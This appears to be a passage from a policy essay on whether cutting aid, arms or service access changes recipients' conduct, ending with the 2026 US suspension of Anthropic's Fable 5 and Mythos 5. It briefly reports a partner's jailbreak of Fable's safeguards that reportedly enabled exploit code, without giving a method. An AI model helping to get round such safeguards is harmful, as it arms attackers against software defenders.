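The study is also limited as evidence about conditions, because the United States mostly didn't punish defiance in those years, so the data contain few examples of governments losing aid for bad behaviour. We can learn from them about aid as Washington gave it, but much less about what a consistent threat would have done.

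### Paying difficult partners more

The negative correlation could also arise if aid works. Suppose every $10 million of aid raises a government's cooperation by one point on a 100-point scale. A friendly government that would score 70 without aid gets $10 million and scores 71. A difficult one that would score 30 gets $100 million, because the United States badly needs its airfields, and scores 40. The difficult government gets ten times the aid and cooperates far less, even though aid raised both scores.

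Sullivan, Tessman and Li tried to deal with this. One of their models estimates the effects of aid and cooperation on each other, and another allows for possible differences between countries that receive aid and those that don't. These methods help, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

Total aid is also a crude measure of what a government has to lose. In *Building Partner Capacity*, Sullivan, Rincon Alvarez and Marx (2024) assembled more than 32,000 records of American security aid from 2000 to 2019, ranging from tanks to English lessons. A general might do far more to keep the tanks than to keep the lessons.

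Brekhov's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) explains the correlation differently. In Brekhov's model, aid is partly insurance that steadies the recipient's income. If more aid arrives in lean years, when the recipient can do least for the donor, then aid and cooperation will move in opposite directions even though both sides are keeping their bargain. A donor that cut aid whenever cooperation dipped would cancel the insurance just when the recipient needed it. The model also implies that an efficient bargain lets the recipient spend some of the aid on its own priorities. Brekhov's examples of Pakistan and Yemen illustrate the model but don't test it.

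A badly chosen condition can make things worse. For example, a government that receives aid because it has a terrorist problem has less reason to solve it. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015), President Saleh probably learned that Yemen without al-Qaeda was just another poor country after the United States reduced aid in 2005. The article partly attributes a series of suspicious prison escapes, and Saleh's amnesty deals with al-Qaeda members, to a wish to attract security aid, though Saleh's motives are hard to prove. When al-Qaeda later tried to bomb American airliners, a Yemeni official called the planned attacks "a blessing for us".

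Studies of withdrawals can also miss successful threats, because donors often make threats in private. *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* (Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, 2024) notes that threats to cut development aid are hard to observe. If a private threat works, the donor never suspends the aid, and nobody records a success. Researchers therefore mostly see suspensions where a warning had already failed or the donor never gave one. Some donors also use conditions to reassure voters at home. British aid officials kept using them for this purpose, though they generally doubted that conditions could force political change abroad.

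### When a cut-off makes a government more violent

Military aid can encourage a leader to take risks, as insurance can make a driver careless. Boutton (2021), in *Military aid, regime vulnerability, and the escalation of political violence*, studied this moral hazard with data from 1982 to 2010. To separate cause from effect, Boutton used an instrument, a source of variation in aid that shouldn't otherwise affect violence. American military aid increased violence against new regimes, particularly new democracies, and against all personalist regimes, where one leader holds most of the power. It had no effect in other established regimes. Boutton argues that insecure leaders shut rivals out of power because they expect further aid to help them contain the backlash.

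In *Arming the Peace*, Sullivan, Blanken and Rice (2020) studied state repression after 171 civil conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012. Military aid and arms deliveries both increased repression, measured by torture, unlawful killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Development aid was associated with better human rights.

Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, found that arms embargoes can increase repression. They examined embargoes worldwide from 1989 to 2004 and argue that a government with a weakened army may repress civilians as another way to deal with its opponents. The effect was milder when the government could still get weapons from other suppliers. The substitutes that weaken a supplier's leverage may therefore also spare some civilians from repression.

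Both results can be right. A government that never received the weapons may have a very different army from one that loses its supply in the middle of a war. Embargoes also tend to come when violence is already getting worse, so their effect is difficult to separate from that trend.

Broader reviews disagree on how well embargoes work. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Arms embargoes* covers 16 reports, only one of which dealt directly with mass atrocities. The findings were mixed, but there was relatively strong evidence that embargoes work better alongside other measures. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) is more optimistic and concludes that sanctions in civil wars are most likely to succeed when they target military capability. *Irrelevant Or Malevolent?* (2005) argues that UN embargoes in civil wars are rarely enforced and unlikely to change anyone's political position.

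An unenforced arms embargo is a weak test of whether withdrawing access changes behaviour. Even a well-enforced one might reduce the fighting just by leaving an army short of shells, without changing what its leaders want. Such denial may be worth having, but it isn't evidence that the embargo induced them to behave differently.

### Dalton's four cases

Dalton compared four attempts to change a government's conduct by withholding support, in terms of donor and recipient vulnerability. Donor vulnerability is how much cutting support would put the donor's other interests in the recipient at risk. Recipient vulnerability is how much the recipient depends on the donor. In the deterrence formula, a vulnerable donor has a low q and a vulnerable recipient faces a high s.

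| Case | Donor vulnerability | Recipient vulnerability | Dalton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Sierra Leone, 2007 | Low | High | Behaviour changed |
| United States and El Salvador, 1980–92 | High, then falling | High | Mixed |
| United States and Rwanda, 2012 | Low | Low | A signal to other states |
| United States and Egypt, 2011–13 | High | Low | Failure |

In 2007 Sierra Leone's ruling party lost relatively free and fair elections and signalled that it intended to stay in office. Britain froze its budget support until the party gave way and accepted the result. The threat was painful because foreign donors paid for 80% of the government's budget, and believable because Britain had few strategic interests there.

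Dalton thinks the transfer of power probably wouldn't have happened without this pressure. That may be right, but the opposition had just won the vote and the country had recently been through a civil war, so the party might have left office anyway. The case is also a weak test of withholding weapons, because Britain froze money that helped pay for the whole government.

El Salvador's army faced two cut-offs, about ten years apart. After four American churchwomen were murdered in December 1980, the United States stopped all aid for a few months pending an investigation. Congress then made aid depend on improvements in human rights, but the Reagan administration feared a left-wing victory in the civil war and kept supporting the army. Annual military aid peaked at nearly $197 million (in 1986 dollars). Salvadoran officers could reasonably conclude that the United States would not let them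 lose the war.

In 1989 Salvadoran soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. A US congressional investigation found that senior officers were complicit. In late 1990 Congress withheld half of El Salvador's military aid, though Dalton describes the cut as a complete freeze. The Bush administration moved to restore the aid in January 1991. The Salvadoran government signed a peace agreement in January 1992, after at least 70,000 people had died.

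The end of the Cold War made the second threat more believable, because the United States had less reason to protect the army. But it also weakened the rebels' foreign backers, and both sides were exhausted and asked the UN to mediate, so the aid cut can't fully explain the peace. In late 1991, the United States began pressing a more specific demand, that the government disband two security forces that had supplied men to death squads. Sullivan and colleagues recount that the government abolished them and that the postwar police force was more humane and accountable.

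The United States wanted Rwanda to stop supporting a rebel militia in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2012 it withheld $200,000 of military aid, or 0.25% of Rwanda's $80 million military budget. It didn't clearly explain why, partly to protect intelligence sources, and the units that lost support weren't the ones that had committed the crimes.

Dalton finds that this cut didn't change Rwanda's conduct, and attributes the change to delays to international loans and President Kagame's dislike of bad publicity. Congolese and UN troops also defeated the rebels in November 2013, which left Rwanda with much less to support. Dalton suggests that the cut may still have warned other governments, but doesn't identify one that behaved differently because of it.

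### The argument over Egypt

Egypt's army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013. That October the United States held back 20 F-16 fighters, 10 Apache helicopters, 20 Harpoon missiles and kits for 125 tanks. It made delivery conditional on "credible progress" towards an elected civilian government. Egypt responded with one of the worst periods of repression in its modern history.

Rounds (2019), in *The Case Against Arms Embargos, Even for Saudi Arabia*, calls the US hold on arms to Egypt "an abject failure". The United States lifted the hold in 2015, though Egypt's policies had barely changed. Egypt had bought only American fighters for over three decades, but that year it agreed to buy nearly 50 Russian and more than two dozen French ones. Rounds, then a US Air Force officer, argues that buyers under an embargo usually look for other suppliers instead of changing their behaviour.

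Miller and Binder (2019) reply in *The Case for Arms Embargoes Against Uncooperative Partners* that Washington never gave the hold a fair chance. Shortly after announcing it, senior American officials told the Egyptians that the aid would soon resume. Maintenance and some other military support continued throughout. Miller worked on Egypt at the National Security Council during this period, so he was well placed to know, though he also had some reason to defend the policy.

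Miller and Binder argue that smaller demands worked better even with Egypt. American diplomats used the hold to stop the government enforcing a September 2014 deadline for charities and campaign groups to register under a repressive law. Later, the United States suspended $195 million in military aid and released it in return for commitments to settle a criminal case against 41 foreign NGO workers and to suspend military cooperation with North Korea. These gains were modest, and the later ones were only commitments to act. But because the recipient was the same, the contrast with the larger demands suggests that the size of the demand matters.

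They also cite Israel, which cancelled a sale of drone equipment to China in 2005 after the United States suspended a joint weapons project. They say a senator's hold on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, together with threatened legislation, helped bring about a deal in Yemen over the port of Hodeidah. This example is less clear because Saudi Arabia was also facing international outrage at the time over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

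Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Rounds looks mainly at where the buyer gets its next weapons, while Miller and Binder look at whether it met a particular demand. A buyer can meet the demand and still turn to another supplier, as Indonesia did. Rounds counts the American embargo of 1999 as a failure because Indonesia ordered Russian fighters in 2003 and kept buying Russian weapons after the embargo ended. But in September 1999, within days of the United States cutting military ties, Indonesia agreed to let an international force into East Timor. It was also threatened with the loss of international loans, so the arms cut-off wasn't the only pressure. The cut-off may have helped the United States get that agreement quickly but reduced its influence over Indonesia for years afterwards.

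Rounds's advice on Saudi Arabia has a similar weakness. He concedes that replacing American weapons would be extremely difficult and costly for the Saudis. Brookings' *It's time to stop US arms sales to Saudi Arabia* puts the American share of Saudi arms imports at 73% and the British share at 13%. A country in that position could eventually diversify its suppliers, but it would struggle to do so in the middle of a war.

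Miller and Binder doubt that an arms hold will change a government's position on anything it considers existential, and the other side agrees. Rounds notes that Egypt's leaders believed they were in mortal peril, and a general who thinks elections would put him in prison won't hold them in exchange for 20 fighter jets.

### Bombs for Israel

In May 2024 the United States paused one weapons shipment to Israel, a close ally. More than a million people were sheltering in and around Rafah, in southern Gaza, and President Biden wanted to keep Israel from attacking the crowded parts of the city. The shipment contained 1,800 bombs of 2,000 pounds each and 1,700 of 500 pounds each. Biden told CNN that he would withhold more weapons if Israel went into the city. Most other American supplies continued.

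Israeli tanks reached the centre of Rafah before the end of the month, after most of the people sheltering there had fled. American officials said the operation was more limited than they had feared and had not crossed the president's line. The administration released the 500-pound bombs in July, and President Trump released the larger ones in January 2025.

The hold may have made Israel more cautious, but the months of American advice before it may have done so too. The administration may also have interpreted its own demand more loosely once Israel had gone in. Neither government had publicly defined a "major" operation, so each could say that the other had respected its position. The immediate loss to Israel was small, because it had other bombs and the hold covered a single shipment.

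### What the successes had in common

In each successful case, the demand was specific, the recipient depended heavily on what it stood to lose, the threat was believable, and the recipient knew how to get its access back. The table rates some of the cases above, and two more from Dalton, on these four features. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Specific demand? | High dependence? | Believable threat? | Clear way back? | Demand met? |
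|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's drone deal with China, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone's election, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sectarian commanders in Iraq, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Egypt's NGO case and North Korea ties | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Egypt promised to |
| Egypt's return to elected government, 2013–15 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
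| Bahrain's reforms, 2011–12 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Rwanda and the Congolese rebels, 2012 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Not because of the arms cut |

In the Iraqi case, American officials warned the prime minister that certain brigades might lose their deliveries of food, fuel or ammunition unless he removed their sectarian commanders. He removed some of them. The threat targeted the problem units and involved supplies, such as food, that a brigade can't go long without.

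In Bahrain, the United States restricted aid to the army, although the internal security forces had committed most of the abuses against protesters. Bahrain bought munitions and vehicles from Brazil, China and Turkey instead. The government carried out some reforms, but the United States then released arms just as a new crackdown was starting, and hardliners took the delivery as a victory.

A specific demand can also be a large one. In the early 1990s, donors jointly suspended non-humanitarian aid to Kenya and Malawi, and both governments reluctantly allowed multiparty elections, according to a review by Cheeseman and colleagues. The demand threatened the rulers' hold on power, but it was clear, and the donors acted together. When the European Union suspended aid to Ethiopia in 2021 over the war in Tigray, the prime minister did not give in. The review also finds that authoritarian governments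 with no serious opposition are especially able to resist such pressure, and that leaders can sometimes gain support at home by presenting a suspension as foreign bullying.

There are good reasons to doubt that copying these features would reliably change behaviour. Most of the cases come from people arguing for or against a policy, who had reason to choose examples that suited them. It is also easier to call a threat believable after it has worked. And specific demands may succeed partly because suppliers ask for things the recipient doesn't much mind giving up. Egypt, for example, could settle one criminal case and go on imprisoning its own citizens.

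Dalton thinks offering extra support for reform may work better than taking existing support away, especially where the donor has little leverage. The evidence for this comes mostly from development aid, because there are few examples involving weapons. Cheeseman and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether targeted suspensions work better than general ones, so the advice to target them is based on reasoning and a few cases.

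### Warnings and suspensions online

The best-documented responses to losing access to AI models and cloud services are evasion. Alibaba switched to new accounts when Anthropic closed its old ones, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data out of Microsoft's reach. Neither is known to have changed the behaviour that led to the cut-off.

The AI companies' threat reports mostly describe what users did before being banned. They don't include the rate at which customers broke the rules again after a warning or temporary suspension, and that rate is needed to judge whether these measures change behaviour. It can't be measured from accounts that stay closed, because they have no later activity.

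Social media offers better evidence. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler, Bonneau and Tucker ran an experiment on Twitter users who had posted hateful language and followed someone whose account Twitter had just suspended. The researchers publicly warned a random selection of these users that they could lose their accounts too. A single warning reduced the share of their tweets containing hateful language by up to 10% over the following week, and the most effective wording reduced it by 15% to 20%. The effect was short-lived, but the researchers could not suspend anyone, and a warning from Twitter itself might have had a larger effect.

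Actual enforcement can also change behaviour. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored each comment and usually deleted those above a threshold, so the researchers could compare comments just above and just below it. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also commented less, but that effect didn't last as long.

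After Reddit closed several abusive forums in 2015, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that more of the forums' users than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The study did not follow the people who left, and they may have behaved just as badly elsewhere.

These results probably apply best to careless AI customers, such as a security firm whose staff share a login or forget to record permission for a test. An insulting comment is often impulsive, and a warning may make someone reconsider. A criminal paid to write phishing emails already knows the rules and has budgeted for new accounts.

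AI companies could measure the effect themselves, but comparing customers before and after a warning would be misleading. Suppose a customer breaks a minor rule about twice a month on average. If the company sends a warning after a month with five violations, the next month will probably have fewer, whether or not the warning had any effect.

The supplier could instead randomly give some minor violators a warning and others a one-week suspension. If 30% of the warned customers would break the rules again within three months, and a suspension reduced this to 25%, the supplier would need about 1,250 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in six months, so a large company should easily find enough minor violators. The supplier would have to exclude dangerous violations, because it can't responsibly wait to see what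 happens after those.

The harder problem is recognising suspended customers who come back under another name. A supplier that failed to recognise them would wrongly count them as reformed. It could avoid this by studying vetted customers, whose identities it has checked, but there may be too few of them. If 5% of 900 vetted firms broke a minor rule, the 45 firms would make two groups of 22 and 23, enough to detect only a very large effect.

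## When governments decide who may use a model

An AI company that suspends a customer can decide how long the suspension lasts and what the customer must do to regain access. In June 2026 the US government took over those decisions for Anthropic's two newest models, and every customer lost access to both models on the same evening.

### From a voluntary review to an export ban

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to set up a review of the strongest models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days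 before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or create any rights that a company could enforce in court.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it.

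At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

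On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and, in a second letter, allowed organisations on a government list to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the permission covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

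On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to hold back a wider release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), described the partners as roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved.

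| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Some Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | US organisations on a government list | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Open to the public | US organisations on the list, with more under discussion | About 20 customers |
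| 8 July | Open to the public | As before | Cleared for a broad launch |

### What the conditions tested

Good behaviour could not have let any customer keep access to Fable 5 on 12 June. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government after its Canadian staff lost access to the models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Nobody had accused Legion's staff of misuse.

By 26 June the condition for using Mythos 5 had changed from nationality to official approval. A French engineer could now use the model, but only if their employer was on the list of approved organisations. Officials may have considered how the listed organisations had behaved. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", but the department didn't explain how an organisation could get onto the list.

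The clearest condition on conduct applied to Anthropic itself. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. DW reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic was now in effect a recipient, because the government could withdraw its permission to sell.

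The ban seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Within 18 days of the ban, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the weakness and had promised the government earlier access to its models. The demand was fairly specific, the threat was credible and Anthropic had a great deal to lose, much as in the more successful arms cases, where governments gave way.

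It is less clear how much this improved safety. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A network address suggests where a user is, which is weak evidence of citizenship. Even checking passports wouldn't have been enough, because the export rules treat a foreigner with permanent US residence like a citizen. When people use the model through another company's app, the supplier may see only the app's credential.

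Suppose a service has 600,000 American users, each worth $20 a month, and 400,000 foreign ones. Let F be the expected penalty for each foreign national it serves that month, and e the share of them who get past its checks. Staying open makes sense only if

600,000 × 20 > 400,000 × e × F.

In an example with invented numbers, a company with no check has an e of 1 and should close if F is above $30. A check that stops 99% of foreign nationals would let it stay open until F reached $3,000. Deliberately breaking export controls can also be a crime, as the chip smuggling cases show, so a company that can't tell which users are foreign nationals will probably shut down.

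This also helps explain why the more dangerous model came back first. Mythos 5 had few users, all organisations that Anthropic already knew, so Anthropic could restrict access to a list of approved users. Fable 5 was for the public, so such a list was impractical.

A government could avoid the next general shutdown by giving suppliers time to build the checks, but millions of ordinary users could then end up handing over identity documents because of a rule meant for a few foreign intelligence services. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

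### The government's reasons

Lutnick told Anthropic that the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo reported that his letter did not mention cybersecurity.

Sacks gave a different reason in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. He claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and presented the export ban as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product before safety.

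The two reasons fit together if a jailbroken Fable was as good as Mythos, because any foreign agency with an ordinary account would have had a powerful hacking tool. The fear of diversion was also plausible. Anthropic later reported that someone probably linked to the Chinese military had reached Claude through Moonshot. But that access came through fraudulent accounts, and a nationality rule might only have made American-looking accounts more expensive.

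### The critics' case

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. According to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already present. If he is right, the ban kept almost no capabilities from attackers.

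Officials may have known more than they disclosed. In an 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind its decision. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If those abilities were the danger, it is hard to see why only one company's models needed a ban.

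Lawyers also doubted that the government had the power to do this. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but his ban covered foreigners from every country.

Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology to them. Someone typing questions into Fable never sees its parameters or code. The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets users extract what they can't see. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the country a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

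Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Anthropic negotiated instead of taking the question to court, so customers still can't be sure whether the government could do it again.

### Licensing in practice

In early August officials showed the finished review framework to a few companies but declined to publish it. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, a developer would limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Industry did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments. Semafor reported concern that companies left out of the briefing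 might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the scheme was voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. That think tank is usually critical of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". OpenAI's behaviour fits this view. It went along with the limited launch, though it objected to the approach as a long-term arrangement because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. However, the government cleared GPT-5.6 after 12 days, within the 30 allowed by the order.

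The framework also leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. Officials could therefore delay an American model capable of hacking while a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a similar one.

In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments may make developers more careful, but they don't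 set out the reasons a customer could lose access to a model.

### China's draft and the abandoned diffusion rule

China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers.

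Lutnick's letter did almost the reverse by stopping foreigners from using models that were still on American-controlled computers. China's condition is much easier to check, because a company knows when it installs a model in a foreign data centre but may not know the nationality of someone using its website. The Chinese approach also keeps the model where its developer can switch it off. However, it doesn't stop a foreign criminal from opening an account, and the exemption leaves many capable Chinese models free to download.

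China at least published its list before making it final, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach to AI exports with its diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule put the parameters of some advanced models under export control. It also capped chip exports to many countries, but let companies that met security standards buy more. A company could meet those standards by changing its conduct, for example by guarding its data centre better.

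The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". Companies had not yet had to comply with most of it, so there is no record of whether the promise of more chips would have improved anyone's security. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable a year later, it lacked the control category for model parameters that the rule would have created.

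### What a wrong decision costs

The June ban took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant for. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government reported. Glasswing's findings required 67 fixes a day, so losing two weeks would delay fixes for about 940 flaws. The true figure is probably much lower, because the ban did not cover Anthropic's other models and partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

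The loss of trust may last longer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that people outside the United States have seen a frontier model become unavailable overnight and may turn to national or open-weight models. HSF Kramer advised businesses to make contingency plans for losing American AI tools. A customer that follows this advice would lose less from any later suspension, including a justified one for misconduct.

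It is hard to measure how many customers have moved. RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British plan for a home-grown frontier model, but officials and companies must have been working on both before June. Singapore's national AI programme was already building on Alibaba's Qwen. The ban gave supporters of such projects a good argument, but it may not have brought the projects any users.

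RUSI also worries that the arrangement leaves suppliers open to government pressure. Without shared standards, each company sets its own tiers and negotiates on its own with Washington. A company that wants government contracts, or has just lost them as Anthropic had, is poorly placed to refuse a request, so officials could influence which customers it serves and what its models will do. RUSI calls this "capture" and thinks a common standard would make it easier for companies to resist.

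Secret approval also makes it easy to favour political allies. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to the newest model before an election and leaving out the other party. Nothing like that is known to have happened. But Defence Secretary Hegseth celebrated the ban on Fable as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and a federal court later found that the government had retaliated against the company in the Pentagon dispute. The limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the ban counts against the idea that the ban was meant only to punish Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether punishment was a motive, because the government published neither its test nor the results.

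### Making conditions fair and predictable

A recipient can adjust its behaviour to a rule only if it knows the rule. It also needs to know what it did wrong and to have a way to challenge a mistaken decision and regain access. Existing schemes provide these unevenly.

| Scheme | Published criteria | Graduated steps | Reasons and appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's June 2026 ban | No | None at first, then an approved list | No details of the concern; only the courts | Yes, but negotiated afterwards |
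| US review framework | No, and the threshold is classified | Review, then trusted partners, then release | Officials may share test results; no enforceable rights | Unknown |
| US arms law | Yes | Pauses in practice, loss of eligibility in law | Reports to Congress; a state can protest through diplomats | Yes, once the violation ends and the state gives assurances |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Partly | Two levels of access | In August, no explanation or appeal after a failed identity check | OpenAI may ask for new assurances |
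| Anthropic's cyber programme | Yes | Three tiers | A rejected applicant can try again after seven days | None set out after misconduct |

The arms law has the best rules, but the State Department's unfinished investigations show that rules achieve little if nobody applies them. Companies could improve their own schemes with little effort by explaining refusals and telling removed members when they may reapply.

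The most urgent gap for governments is the lack of published criteria for deciding who may use a model. The EU's AI Act offers a partial example. RUSI notes that its Articles 91 and 92 set out when the EU's AI Office may demand information and evaluate a model. However, these articles cover the regulator's access and don't give customers a right to keep theirs.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A government could attach a different response to each level of severity, from a private request for a fix to a full suspension. It shouldn't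 simply adopt the companies' scores, because the companies would be grading their own products.

The best objection to this is that a government may need to act quickly on evidence it can't reveal. But Fable had already been public for three days when the letter arrived, so another day would have added fairly little risk. Anthropic says it established on 12 June that GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. With a day's notice, it could have told officials this before they took the model away from everyone.

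A real emergency would leave no time even for that, so the government could impose a short suspension that expires unless it shows its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary. Conner similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The expiry date would limit the harm from a mistaken suspension and put the burden of proof on the government, which has the evidence.

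Such an order could also exempt customers who had already passed an identity check and had a clean record, as Commerce roughly did with its list on 26 June. Suppliers would have to do the checks beforehand, and a few well-disguised misusers would keep their access during the emergency. But honest customers would have a reason to get vetted and to behave well afterwards, which the June ban did not give them.
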